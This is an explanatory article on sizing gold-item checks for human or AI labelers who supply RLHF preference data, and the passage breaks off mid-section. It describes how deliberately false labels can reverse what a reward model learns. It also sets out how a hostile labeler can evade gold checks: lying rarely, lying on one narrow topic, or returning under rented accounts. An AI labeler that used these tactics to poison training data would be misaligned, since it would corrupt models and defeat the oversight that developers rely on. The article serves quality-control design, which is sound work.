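# How many gold-standard items are needed to police untrusted human or AI labelers?

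## What are gold items, and why are labelers not trusted?

Companies that build AI models buy large numbers of labels to train them. A label is a judgment, such as which of two model-written answers to a question is better, whether a photograph shows a cyclist, or whether a message is a threat. The labeler who supplies it may be a person or, increasingly, another AI model. The buyer doesn't know the right answers and seldom knows the labelers. A common remedy is to use gold items, which are tasks whose correct answers the buyer already knows. The buyer mixes them unmarked among the other tasks and uses each labeler's accuracy on them to estimate that labeler's accuracy on the rest.

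How many gold items a buyer needs depends on what a bad label can do, and on who might be supplying it.

### From a label to a trained model

Many of these labels are preference labels, judgments of which of two model answers is better. Developers use them in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's request. They then collect preference labels and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards producing answers like those that scored well.

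Labelers who give preferences or scores are often called raters, and their work is repetitive reading. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes contractors who rate ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI. They read a real user's prompt, summarize what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of responses. Other projects use a five- or eight-point scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better". According to Lambert, developers often discard the strength of the preference and train only on whether the rater preferred A or B.

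The reward model turns those choices into scores through one formula. If r_A and r_B are its scores for the two answers, the probability it gives to a labeler preferring A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training adjusts the model to minimize the loss, −log P, where P is the probability the model gives to the answer the labeler chose. P depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. Suppose A really is better and the model already scores it two points higher, so that P is 0.88 for A. A label for A then gives a loss of 0.13 and changes little. A false label for B gives a loss of 2.13 and pushes the scores together about seven times as hard as the true label pushes them apart. A true label that the model had rated equally unlikely would have the same effect, so training can't distinguish the two.

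Over many labels on similar pairs, the pushes balance and the gap settles near log(q / (1 − q)), where q is the share of labels that favour the better answer. Suppose, as an idealised case, that 40 of 100 labelers are always right. If the other 60 guess, 70 percent of the labels are right and the gap is 0.85, which is too small, but the reward model still scores the better answer higher. If the 60 deliberately pick the worse answer, only 40 percent of the labels are right, the gap is −0.41, and the reward model scores the worse answer higher. Deliberately false labels can therefore reverse what the reward model learns, while guessing only weakens it. The false labels need to be a majority only on one narrow subject, however large the whole data set is.

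The last training step then passes the error on to the language model, which is trained on the reward model's scores, not the labels. The reward model also scores answers to prompts that no labeler saw, so a false label can affect the language model's behaviour on questions unlike the one it was about. How much harm a given number of false labels does is an empirical question.

Preference labels are also hard to check because the chosen answer only has to be better than the other one. Lambert points out that both may be right or both wrong. The data comes with no answer key, so someone the buyer trusts has to write one.

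### A small example

Suppose a company has 9,000 pairs of replies to compare and hires 100 labelers, each of whom gets 100 tasks. Ninety of those tasks are ordinary items, whose answers the company wants to learn. The other ten are gold items, whose answers it already knows. For example, a gold item might ask which of two replies gives the correct dose of a common medicine, when a pharmacist has already told the company the answer.

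The gold share, written g, is the fraction of a labeler's tasks that are gold items, here 10 in 100, or 0.10. The company draws these items from its gold set, the distinct gold items it has prepared. If 100 labelers each answer 10 gold items, they give 1,000 gold answers in total, so with a gold set of 50, each item goes to 20 labelers on average. The company pays for 10,000 labels but learns something new about its data from only the 9,000 that aren't gold answers.

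After the labels come in, the company could also run an expert audit, in which a trusted expert redoes 200 of the 9,000 ordinary comparisons, picked at random. The company prepares gold items beforehand and can reuse them, but a labeler might learn to spot them. It picks the audited items only after submission, so no labeler can behave better on them than on the rest. However, each audited label takes expert time, and the expert's answer can be used to check only that label. An audit of this size covers about two labels per labeler, which is decent evidence about the whole batch but hardly any about a particular person.

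Neither device is new or specific to language models. Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues (2018), in *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing*, a survey of research on giving small tasks to an open crowd, list comparison with a known truth among the ways to measure accuracy. They explain that requesters need to check the work because it comes from people of unknown or varied skill and motivation. They also found that many studies agreed that the platforms of the time were poorly defended against cheating and manipulation.

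### Careful, careless and hostile

A careful labeler reads the task and tries to get it right, but still makes mistakes, sometimes many if the task is hard. A buyer who expects a perfect score on gold items will therefore dismiss good labelers. A careless labeler guesses or hurries to save effort and isn't trying to steer the result. Guessing on two-way choices gets about half the gold items right. A hostile labeler gives false labels on purpose to change what the trained model does. One who answers falsely everywhere scores worse than chance on gold items and is the easiest to catch, but a clever one answers truthfully wherever a test seems likely.

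AI labelers fit this scheme badly. According to Lambert, developers adopted them because machine-made data is far cheaper and easier to revise than human data, and because models from the GPT-4 generation onwards became consistent enough to judge other models' answers. An AI labeler doesn't get bored, but when it misjudges some kind of answer, it tends to do so every time. Adding more copies of it repeats the mistake, whereas a large group of people would have disagreed with one another.

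The buyer cannot tell which labelers are of which type, because it usually deals with a vendor and not with the labelers themselves. Lambert describes the usual arrangement, in which the buyer and a data vendor agree on written instructions and the vendor then delivers labels in weekly batches. A smaller contract, worth about $500,000, runs for about six weeks. Buyers expect to discard more of the early batches than of later ones for poor quality. Lambert adds that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

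How the work under such contracts is done is mostly hidden, and what the public knows comes from leaks. The most direct recent evidence is *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a September article in the technology news outlet 404 Media based on internal documents and interviews with anonymous contractors. According to one document, the OpenAI projects concerned can include more than ten thousand contractors. Two of the three contractors Cox interviewed about those projects said their employers had dismissed people for using AI to do the work. One of the three admitted doing so and showed him what looked like a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Another said "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands, but that is an impression, and nobody has published a rate.

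Under their instructions, reviewers, the contractors who check other contractors, must not use AI detectors because "they are not reliable". Instead, they must judge the overall pattern of repeated words, machine-like punctuation and tasks finished suspiciously fast. They must not tell the person under suspicion what raised the suspicion, since that would make the next offence easier to hide. Two of Cox's contractors worked for Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI training. A Mercor spokesperson said that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it removes an expert as soon as it confirms a case.

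Gold items measure whether an answer is right, not where it came from, so a contractor who pastes every task into a good chatbot may pass easily. The buyer then pays for human judgment but gets AI labels it could have bought for much less.

A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst response on purpose to sabotage the training. This is one anonymous person's account, unchecked against any data, but it is some evidence that hostile labelers exist. The same person said that at other times they "pay zero attention to the results and choose randomly". A labeler can switch between carelessness and sabotage within a shift. The contractor doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating as well.

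Careless work done for money has a longer record. *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, by Landymore, summarises internal documents that the magazine *Inc.* obtained in 2025 from Scale AI, a data-labeling company in which Meta had just bought a 49 percent stake. The documents concern "Bulba Experts", a programme that supplied training work for Google's AI. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors submitted large amounts of what the documents called spam: gibberish, false information and reasoning copied from a chatbot. Former contractors said that many of the spammers still got paid, and that some returned under a disguised location after being caught. A former queue manager recalled that the staff who assigned contributors once sent 800 spammers at the same time. Supervisors were advised to check entries with ZeroGPT, the kind of detector that the 2026 reviewers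 are not allowed to use. Scale AI said the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before anything reached customers. Both accounts could be partly true, since a good filter can keep spam from customers even when a programme receives a lot of it. The published material does not show how good Scale AI's filter was.

Another weakness is that the person using an account may not be its owner. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, two reporters posed online as a buyer and a renter of accounts on Outlier, a labeling platform that Scale AI owns. They found a trade in verified European and North American accounts, which pay better, with much of the work going to people in Kenya and elsewhere. One worker said that the Canadian owner of an account let him keep half the earnings. Another man said Outlier had blocked forty of his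 accounts. Some of the trade is simple fraud, and one seller took $100 from the reporters and delivered nothing. According to the news summary *AI training is booming*, at least 100 Facebook groups have offered such accounts, real and fake. Outlier answered that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts. A gold record belongs to an account, so if the owner passes the test and then rents the account out, the record doesn't measure the work of the person now using it.

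Some companies respond by watching labelers more closely. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Outlier's freelancers face identity checks and screen monitoring. On October 27, 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints about these practices in four European countries. Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Regulators have not found any wrongdoing. A camera or screen recording can show who is working and perhaps how fast, but not whether their answers are right. To check that, the buyer still needs some answers of its own to compare with.

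### Four meanings of "how many"

A buyer who asks how many gold items are enough may want any of four numbers, and all four are different for the company with 100 labelers.

| The number | In the example | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Gold answers per labeler | 10 | How surely the company can tell a bad labeler from a good one |
| Gold share of tasks (g) | 10 percent | How much of the paid work goes on testing |
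| Distinct items in the gold set | 50 | How often each item comes round, and how soon labelers may learn it |
| Trusted judgments for the whole data set | 250 | How much work the company needs from people it trusts |

The last figure adds the 50 judgments that went into the gold set, at one expert answer each, to the 200 in the audit.

These numbers can change independently. If each labeler did 1,000 tasks and still saw ten gold items, the gold share would drop to 1 percent, but the amount of evidence about each person would stay the same. If the company hired 1,000 labelers on the original terms, the first two numbers would not change, but each of the 50 gold items would appear 200 times. Doubling the audit would raise the count of trusted judgments to 450 without adding any gold items.

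## How many gold answers does it take to tell a bad labeler from a good one?

The number of gold answers needed per labeler is the easiest of the four numbers to calculate. The calculation assumes that a labeler has the same probability p of getting each gold item right, regardless of their other answers. Someone guessing between two options has p = 0.5, while a careful labeler might have p = 0.9. The buyer has to decide from the labeler's right and wrong answers whether the labeler is guessing or careful.

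### A fixed test

The company in the example gives each labeler 10 gold items. Suppose it keeps everyone who gets at least 8 right. A guesser's 10 answers can fall into 1,024 equally likely patterns of right and wrong, and 56 of them contain at least 8 right answers, so a guesser passes 5.5 percent of the time. A labeler who is right 90 percent of the time has a 7 percent chance of failing.

| Gold items | Pass mark | Guesser passes | Labeler with 90% accuracy fails |
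|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 17.2% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 8 | 5.5% | 7.0% |
| 10 | 9 | 1.1% | 26.4% |
| 20 | 15 | 2.1% | 1.1% |

Moving the pass mark only trades one kind of mistake for the other. To reduce both, the buyer needs more gold answers.

If 7 percent of careful labelers fail the test, the share of dismissals that are mistaken depends on how many labelers are guessing. If 20 of the 100 labelers guess and the rest are careful, the company dismisses about 19 guessers and 5 or 6 careful people. If only 5 guess, it dismisses nearly all of them and about 7 careful people, so most of the dismissals are mistaken.

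Repeating a short test makes this worse. Over a six-week contract with 10 fresh gold items and a pass mark of 8 each week, a labeler with 90 percent accuracy has a 35 percent chance of failing at least once. The company would do much better to score all 60 answers as one test. With a pass mark of 45, both error rates are well below 0.1 percent.

### A formula for the number

A standard formula gives the approximate length of a fixed test. Let p₀ be the accuracy of a labeler the buyer wants to keep and p₁ the accuracy of one it wants to dismiss. If both mistakes may happen equally often, the number of gold answers is

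n ≈ [ z (√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²

Here z depends on the error rate the buyer accepts, and is 1.645 for 5 percent. If a labeler's true accuracy is p, their score on n items typically differs from it by about √(p(1 − p)/n). The formula gives the n at which a pass mark can sit z typical deviations above the bad labeler's accuracy and z below the good labeler's. *Sample sizes required*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), derives a more general version in which the two error rates can differ.

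Against a guesser, with 5 percent errors both ways, the results are:

| Accuracy of the honest labeler | Gold answers by the formula | With the correction for short tests |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7 | 9 |
| 90% | 11 | 13 |
| 80% | 24 | 28 |
| 75% | 38 | 42 |
| 65% | 115 | 121 |

The formula uses a smooth bell curve, which fits short tests badly, so the right-hand column adds 1/(p₀ − p₁), a correction that NIST takes from a statistics textbook. The correction matters at 90 percent, where counting every possible outcome shows that the shortest test with both error rates under 5 percent has 13 items and a pass mark of 10.

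The formula divides by the square of the gap between the two accuracies, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of answers needed. A guesser is easy to detect because the gap is wide. In the handbook's example, a factory manager wants to notice when the share of defective products rises from 10 to 20 percent, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and a 10 percent risk of missing the change. The manager has to inspect 102 products, or 112 with the correction. The same calculation applies to telling a labeler with 90 percent accuracy from one with 80 percent, because their error rates are 10 and 20 percent.

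Labelers who are careless only some of the time are even harder to detect. A labeler who could be right 90 percent of the time but guesses on a fifth of the tasks has an accuracy of 82 percent. It takes about 200 gold answers to tell that person from a consistently careful colleague with a 5 percent chance of mistaking either one for the other. That is twice the number of tasks each labeler does in the example. The contractor who told Cox about sometimes choosing at random would be in this group.

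Testing labelers on real preference data can be as demanding. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked how many of a labeler's choices an expert would have to inspect to tell someone who takes every comparison seriously from someone who sometimes chooses at random. They calculated the lowest error rate that any test could achieve, even one that knew how people in general would split on each comparison. On three of their four data sets, bringing that error rate down to a reasonable level took between 100 and 500 inspected labels, because most of the comparisons were so close that even committed labelers disagree on them. The fourth needed far fewer because one answer was usually clearly better. Liu and colleagues remark that a company able to pay experts to inspect that many labels could have them do the labeling instead.

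### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

A test with a fixed number of gold items wastes answers. A labeler who gets the first six of ten items wrong is very unlikely to be careful, and the last four answers will hardly change that conclusion. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced a test that stops once the evidence is strong enough, and it suits gold items well.

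The buyer tracks the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the answers so far would be from a good labeler than from a guesser. It starts at 1. If a good labeler is right 90 percent of the time and a guesser 50 percent, each right answer multiplies the ratio by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The buyer accepts the labeler when the ratio rises to an upper threshold, dismisses them when it falls to a lower one, and otherwise gives another gold item. Maghsoodloo's *Binomial and Sequential Testing* gives the usual thresholds for engineers testing the reliability of parts. For a 5 percent chance of each error (dismissing a good labeler or accepting a guesser), they are 0.95/0.05 = 19 and 0.05/0.95 = 1/19.

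A labeler who gets the first two items wrong is rejected, because the ratio falls to 0.04, below the cutoff of 1/19. Five right answers at the start raise the ratio to 18.9, just short of the 19 needed to pass, so a labeler who makes no mistakes passes after six. It takes nearly three right answers to offset one wrong one.

How long this takes on average follows from a formula that *Optimal curtailed designs for single arm phase II clinical trials* (2019) uses as a yardstick for medical trials, where stopping early spares patients. With equal error rates α it reduces to

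average n ≈ (1 − 2α) · ln((1 − α)/α) / |average change in the logarithm of the ratio per answer|

On average, the logarithm falls by 0.51 per answer for a guesser and rises by 0.37 for the good labeler. The formula therefore gives about 5 gold answers for the guesser and 7 for the good labeler, compared with 11 in the fixed test.

These averages are slightly too low because they assume that the ratio lands exactly on a threshold, when it actually jumps past. Adding up every possible path gives averages of 6.5 and 8.6 answers. The jumps also make the verdicts more reliable than the buyer asked for, with 3.4 percent of guessers passing and 3 percent of good labelers failing. A fixed test with error rates as low as these would need 17 items. This extra reliability isn't guaranteed in every case. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) points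 out that the usual thresholds do not provably keep both errors within their limits, so a cautious buyer can do the same calculation for its own case.

The saving is general. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, studied the idealised case in which evidence arrives continuously, which a long series of small pieces of evidence approximates. They proved that when both errors have the same limit, the sequential test needs between 36 and 75 percent fewer observations on average than a fixed one. The saving is 51 percent when both limits are 5 percent and 58 percent when both are 1 percent, and it approaches 75 percent only when the limits are extremely strict. If the two limits are very small and very unequal, the saving can shrink almost to nothing for whichever type of labeler takes longer to judge.

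Some tests also run much longer than the average. A labeler whose true accuracy is about 75 percent fits neither description, so the ratio drifts up and down and the verdict is close to a coin toss. Buyers therefore need to cap the number of items. *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing*, by Li, Chen and colleagues, works out the best stopping rule under a cap, though for deciding an item's label rather than judging a labeler. The two thresholds move closer together as the cap approaches, so the buyer accepts weaker evidence when few items remain. Stopping early saves money only if the buyer can score answers as they arrive. When a vendor delivers a week's labels at once, the buyer has already paid for every gold answer in the batch. Testing during live work, where a labeler's accuracy may change, also affects what share of the items should be gold.

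### Honest labelers who fail

So far we have assumed that honest labelers are accurate. Many honest labelers are not, especially on hard tasks, and a pass mark set for someone who is 90 percent accurate can wrongly reject them.

| True accuracy of an honest labeler | Fails with 10 items, pass mark 8 | Fails with 20 items, pass mark 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7% | 1% |
| 75% | 47% | 38% |
| 65% | 74% | 75% |

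Doubling the number of gold items to 100 hardly helps the weaker labelers. With a pass mark of 75 percent, someone with 65 percent accuracy would fail about 98 percent of the time, because a longer test measures accuracy more precisely and theirs is below the pass mark. To keep such people and still exclude guessers, the buyer must lower the pass mark to between 50 and 65 percent and use about 115 gold answers, since the two groups' accuracies are so close.

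Whether weaker labelers are worth keeping depends on how the buyer uses the labels. If each item gets only one label, a labeler with 65 percent accuracy gets 35 percent of the items wrong. If several labelers judge each item, weaker ones become useful. When five labelers are each right 75 percent of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority vote is right about 90 percent of the time. The short test with a pass mark of 8 would reject almost half of labelers at that 75 percent level.

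### How well gold sets find spammers in a mixed crowd

In *How Much Spam Can You Take?*, Vuurens, de Vries and Eickhoff tested gold items on a more realistic mix of people. They first paid 33 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate the relevance of web documents to a search query on a five-point scale. They then used the 850 answers to sort the workers by hand into five types.

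| Type | Share of workers | Answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Proper worker, who reads the task and judges well enough | 55% | 75% |
| Sloppy worker, who tries but judges imprecisely | 6% | 45% |
| Random spammer | 21% | 20% |
| Semi-random spammer, who answers a few questions properly to avoid detection | 9% | 52% |
| Uniform spammer, who mostly repeats the same label | 9% | 35% |

The semi-random spammers were right more often than the sloppy workers, which is a problem for any pass mark, though 33 people are too few for firm percentages. A pass mark of 50 percent would pass most of the spammers and fail most of the sloppy workers, who were answering honestly. Adding more gold items would not fix this, because the test would be measuring both groups' accuracy correctly.

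Vuurens and colleagues then simulated crowds in which 5 to 85 percent of the workers were spammers. Honest workers chose the right one of five labels 65 percent of the time on average, and at least five workers judged each document. One system made 30 percent of the questions gold, rejected workers who got fewer than half of them right, replaced their answers, and took a majority vote. The other used no gold. It removed workers whose answers fell far from the consensus or repeated fixed patterns, and it bought extra votes where its two ways of combining answers disagreed. With half the crowd spamming, the system without gold needed fewer votes, and its final labels were about nine percentage points more accurate.

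The consensus rule alone also beat gold when up to half the crowd were spammers. It removed more of the random spammers and rejected fewer proper workers, although the gain in accuracy was at most two points. When more than half were spammers, the rule failed because the many uniform spammers agreed with one another and shifted the consensus.

The nine-point gap therefore only partly measures how well gold works, because the rival method also combined votes better and put more effort into doubtful cases. The simulated spammers also behaved in exactly the ways the rival's detectors looked for. Vuurens and colleagues tried only one gold setting, and they assume that more gold would have improved accuracy at a higher cost. Still, their results undermine the idea that a large share of gold questions is enough by itself. At a 30 percent share, a worker who answers only ten questions gives about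 three gold answers. If passing requires two correct answers out of three, a random spammer choosing among five labels passes 10 percent of the time, and an honest worker with 65 percent accuracy fails 28 percent of the time.

### Labelers who aim for the pass mark

The coin model treats accuracy as fixed, but people who know there is a test can choose how hard to work. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analysed what happens when a company pays a bonus for passing. For a labeler comfortably above the pass mark, more gold questions make the bonus more certain, so the labeler can ease off and still expect to collect it. As the test gets longer, the most profitable level of effort falls towards the level needed to pass.

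Labelers whose quality is close to the passing mark are hard to classify. If labelers' quality were fixed, the variance of the pass-or-fail result would shrink exponentially with the number of gold answers, n. Liu and colleagues proved that when labelers adjust their effort in response to the test, the variance shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), even under the best contract that holds effort at the level the company wants. Going from 10 gold answers to 100 then cuts the variance by a factor of about 4.5.

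A pass mark of 15 out of 20 separates guessers from 90 percent labelers very well, but a labeler who could reach 90 percent and learns of the mark has a reason to let their accuracy slip towards 75. The buyer has to either set the mark near the quality it wants and accept failing more good labelers, or pay by the score so that each right answer earns more. Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens of gold questions, up to a hundred. That range is their practical judgment rather than a result of the proof, and they chose it partly because a small stock is easier for labelers to exploit.

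### Labelers who seldom lie

A hostile labeler has still more reason to look good. Suppose one answers correctly except on a fraction ε of tasks, picked at random, and cannot recognise gold items. The probability that n gold items all miss the lies is (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of catching at least one lie, this has to fall to 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 3/ε

Catching a labeler who lies on 10 percent of tasks takes about 30 gold answers. Catching one who lies on 1 percent takes about 300, and one who lies on 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. Factory inspectors use the same rule in reverse. According to the trade site Process Excellence Network, if 300 units all pass a test, the inspector can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent. The company's 10 gold answers would catch a labeler who lies on 1 percent of tasks about one time in ten.

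Lying less often delays a labeler's dismissal, but it doesn't let more lies through on average. With a gold share of 10 percent, each lie has a one in ten chance of landing on a gold item. If the first such hit gets the labeler dismissed, an average of nine lies get through beforehand, whatever the value of ε.

The buyer can do better by also discarding everything a caught labeler has submitted. Sarmenta, in *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*, analysed this for projects that borrow computing time from volunteers, some of whom may return false results. Let q be the fraction of a volunteer's work that the project checks, n the amount of work each one does, and f the fraction of volunteers who are saboteurs. A saboteur who lies too often gets caught and loses everything, and one who lies too seldom does little damage.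 The worst choice for the project is a lie rate of about 1/(qn), and the share of false results it finally accepts is then at most roughly

(1/(q·n·e)) · f/(1 − f), where e ≈ 2.72

If 5 in 100 labelers are hostile, and we use the company's figures of 100 tasks and a 10 percent gold share, they do the most damage by lying on 10 percent of tasks. A little over a third of them then go uncaught, and about 0.2 percent of the accepted labels are false. This bound depends on keeping caught saboteurs out. If they can return under a new name after every l tasks, Sarmenta puts the bound at about f/(ql), where f is the hostile share of labelers and q is the gold share. That is 2.5 percent for saboteurs who change accounts every 20 tasks, which is a realistic worry because labeling accounts are bought and sold.

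Both the 3/ε rule and Sarmenta's bound assume that one wrong answer proves bad faith. That is reasonable for a computer doing arithmetic, but honest people make mistakes. If honest labelers are right 90 percent of the time, a saboteur who adds lies on 1 percent of tasks is right 89.1 percent of the time, and by the earlier formula it takes about 12,500 gold answers to tell the two apart. If the saboteur lies on 0.1 percent of tasks, it takes 1.2 million. The number grows with 1/ε² because the buyer has to detect a small rise in the ordinary error rate. The 3/ε rule holds only if honest labelers practically never get the gold items wrong and the lies are scattered. A labeler who lies on a single topic can pass any number of gold items about other things.

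## What share of a labeler's tasks should be gold?

Each gold item replaces an ordinary one, so the buyer has to weigh what the item reveals about the labeler against the work lost, but few buyers seem to calculate this. *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers* (Bragg, Mausam and Weld, 2016) reports that buyers on crowdsourcing platforms typically make a fixed 10 to 30 percent of every labeler's tasks gold, and calls this arbitrary. As evidence, it compares three research teams that hired crowds for the same job, finding statements in a text about how two things are related. Zhang's team used 20 percent gold and dismissed labelers below 80 percent accuracy. Gormley's used 30 percent gold and a cut-off of 85 percent, and Angeli's used 13 percent gold and a cut-off of 67 percent. None of the teams explained how they chose their figures.

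### What labeling platforms advise

The platforms' default settings probably helped spread the habit. By default, CrowdFlower, a large platform that the data company Appen later bought, put one gold item on each page of five tasks (20 percent) and set the minimum accuracy at 80 percent. Buyers could change both numbers, but Bragg and colleagues found very little advice on how to choose them.

*Joint Reasoning for Temporal and Causal Relations* (Ning, Feng and colleagues, 2018) describes a use of the system with a lower cut-off. Labelers first had to score above 70 percent on a quiz drawn at random from a gold set written by experts. More gold items then appeared unannounced during the work. Anyone whose accuracy fell below 70 percent lost access to the job, and the researchers discarded all of that person's labels. The job cost about $500, at one cent per response, and took about 15 hours.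 The remaining labelers got 87 percent of the gold items right, which slightly overstates their accuracy because the same gold answers had decided who stayed.

Platforms still give similar advice. Appen's *Quality Management* describes a quiz followed by pages of 5 to 10 tasks, with one hidden gold item per page, so 10 to 20 percent of the tasks after the quiz are gold. Appen's *Guide to test questions* says that buyers choose the frequency in the company's newer tool. Labelbox's *Benchmark* explains that on Labelbox, another labeling platform, the first five tasks are gold and each later task has a 10 percent chance of being gold. A labeler who does 100 tasks therefore answers about 15 gold items, and one who does 1,000 answers about 105.

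Toloka, a platform similar to Mechanical Turk, gave two very different figures in help pages that it updated about two weeks apart in early 2023. *How to check Tolokers* recommends a gold share of at least 1 percent, while the page on the statistics of a labeling job rates anything under 30 percent as low. A minimum and a target can both be sensible, but a range that wide is little help. Another Toloka page has examples of rules for dismissing people after as few as three gold answers, with cut-offs of 40 percent and 60 percent. After exactly three answers, both rules dismiss anyone with fewer than two right, so half of all people guessing between two options would pass.

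Some recommended percentages are shares of the data set, not of each labeler's work. CVAT's *Automated QA, Review & Honeypots*, the manual for an image-labeling tool, recommends that experts label 5 to 15 percent of the images in the data set for comparison. It suggests 100 images for a data set of 2,000, and 8 to 10 for a data set of 30. The precision of the resulting accuracy estimate depends mostly on the number of images checked. If 90 percent of the labels are right, an estimate from 100 of the 2,000 images is typically off by about 3 percentage points, and one from 10 of the 30 by about 8.

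In HumanSignal's labeling software, Label Studio, the buyer sets the number of gold tasks, rather than a percentage, that a labeler must finish before the software may suspend them. If the buyer enters 10, someone who gets the first nine wrong still gets a tenth. This protects careful people from early bad luck, but it uses more gold tasks than a test that can stop early.

### The square-root rule

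*Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, 2013) works out the best number of gold items for labelers who estimate a quantity, such as a price. In its simplest model, each labeler has a bias, a fixed amount by which they guess too high or too low. Their errors scatter randomly around that bias, with variance σ². Each labeler answers ℓ items, of which k are gold.

The buyer first averages a labeler's errors on the k gold items to estimate the bias. The random scatter leaves some error in this estimate, with variance σ²/k. The buyer then subtracts the estimated bias from the labeler's ordinary answers, so that each corrected answer has variance σ² + σ²/k. Finally, the buyer averages the corrected answers of the r labelers who judged the same item. The mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between the final estimate and the truth, is

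(σ²/r) · (1 + 1/k)

More gold items make the second factor smaller, but they also reduce r, because labelers have only ℓ − k tasks left for ordinary items. With a fixed number of labelers and ordinary items, r is proportional to ℓ − k. The error is therefore proportional to

(1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k)

Setting the derivative to zero gives k² + 2k − ℓ = 0, so the best k is √(ℓ + 1) − 1, which is slightly less than √ℓ. The last three columns of the table, calculated from the error formula, show how much larger the error would be with a flat gold share.

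| Tasks per labeler (ℓ) | Best number of gold items (k) | Best gold share | Extra error at 10% gold | At 20% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 20% | 7% | 0% | 7% |
| 100 | 9 | 9% | 0.1% | 7% | 21% |
| 500 | 21 | 4% | 4% | 15% | 32% |
| 2,500 | 49 | 2% | 7% | 20% | 37% |

The company with 100 tasks and 10 gold items per labeler is using almost exactly the best number. It has little reason to be more precise, since anything from 4 to 20 gold items would keep the error within 8 percent of the minimum. But a single gold item per labeler would raise the error by 65 percent, and with none the company could not correct the biases.

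A buyer who doesn't know the labelers' biases effectively loses about two ordinary answers for every gold item. Liu and colleagues show that if each labeler does ℓ tasks and the buyer chooses the best number of gold items, k, the error equals what the buyer would get from ℓ − 2k ordinary answers per labeler if it already knew everyone's bias. Of 100 tasks, about nine should be gold, and the remaining uncertainty about the labeler's bias reduces accuracy as much as losing another nine ordinary answers.

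### Bias, noise and the factor *a*

Labelers can also differ in how much their answers scatter. A buyer can give more weight to the steadier labelers, but must estimate each person's variance from the gold items. Liu and colleagues found that the error is then proportional to (1 + a/k)/(ℓ − k), at least when r and k are large, and that the best k is about √(aℓ).

The factor a depends on what the buyer has to estimate. It is 1 if labelers differ only in bias, 2 if they differ only in variance, and 3 if they differ in both. Variance adds more to a than bias does because k answers determine a variance less precisely than an average. The relative uncertainty is 2/k for the variance and 1/k for the bias, and the two add up when the buyer needs both. As a goes from 1 to 2 to 3, the best number of gold items rises from 9 to 12 to 15 for a labeler who does 100 tasks, and from 49 to 69 to 84 for one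 who does 2,500.

By the same formula, a flat gold share g is right when each labeler does about a(1 − 2g)/g² tasks. The usual range of 10 to 30 percent suits labelers who do between 4 and 80 tasks if a = 1, or between 13 and 240 if a = 3. Labelers on Mechanical Turk commonly did this few tasks. In the three sets of recorded answers that Bragg and colleagues used, labelers averaged between 27 and 62 answers each. A contractor who labels for weeks may do thousands of tasks, and by this formula 20 percent is too much for that person.

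### Using the ordinary answers as well

The two-stage method above judges labelers only by their gold answers. Liu and colleagues also analysed a joint method, which estimates the labelers' biases and the true values together from all the answers. If one labeler's price estimates are always five dollars above everyone else's on the same items, the buyer can see the difference without knowing the true prices.

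Comparing labelers with each other can't reveal an error they all share. If every labeler guesses prices five dollars too low, their answers look exactly like those of unbiased labelers judging goods that are five dollars cheaper. Gold items are needed to detect the shared error, but because it is the same for everyone, all the labelers' gold answers can be pooled to measure it.

For a large random assignment with as many labelers as ordinary items, the same error formula holds with ℓ/n in place of a, where n is the number of ordinary items. The best k is about ℓ/√n. If each labeler does 500 tasks and there are 10,000 ordinary items, the best number of gold items per labeler is about 5 for the joint method and 21 for the two-stage method. As n grows, the joint method's number falls to one.

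The company in the example couldn't use the joint method without paying for several labels per pair. Each of its 9,000 pairs currently goes to only one labeler, so the labelers' ordinary answers don't overlap.

The joint method also depends more on an accurate model of the labelers. Liu and colleagues simulated labelers with biases and different variances, then analysed their answers with a model that assumed no biases. The best k for the two-stage method stayed close to the prediction. The joint method did best when almost half of each labeler's tasks were gold, and even then its error was clearly larger than the two-stage method's. They suggest using very little gold with the joint method if the model fits well, and otherwise switching to the two-stage method or finding a better model.

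### Prices and football scores

Liu and colleagues tested the formulas on two sets of human estimates. In the first, 155 undergraduates guessed the prices of 80 household items from stores such as Amazon and Costco. In the second, 386 people predicted the margins of victory in 245 American football games. The researchers treated professional bookmakers' predictions as the true margins, so they measured agreement with the bookmakers rather than with the final scores. They repeatedly split the items at random into gold and ordinary items, varied k, and looked for the k with the smallest error.

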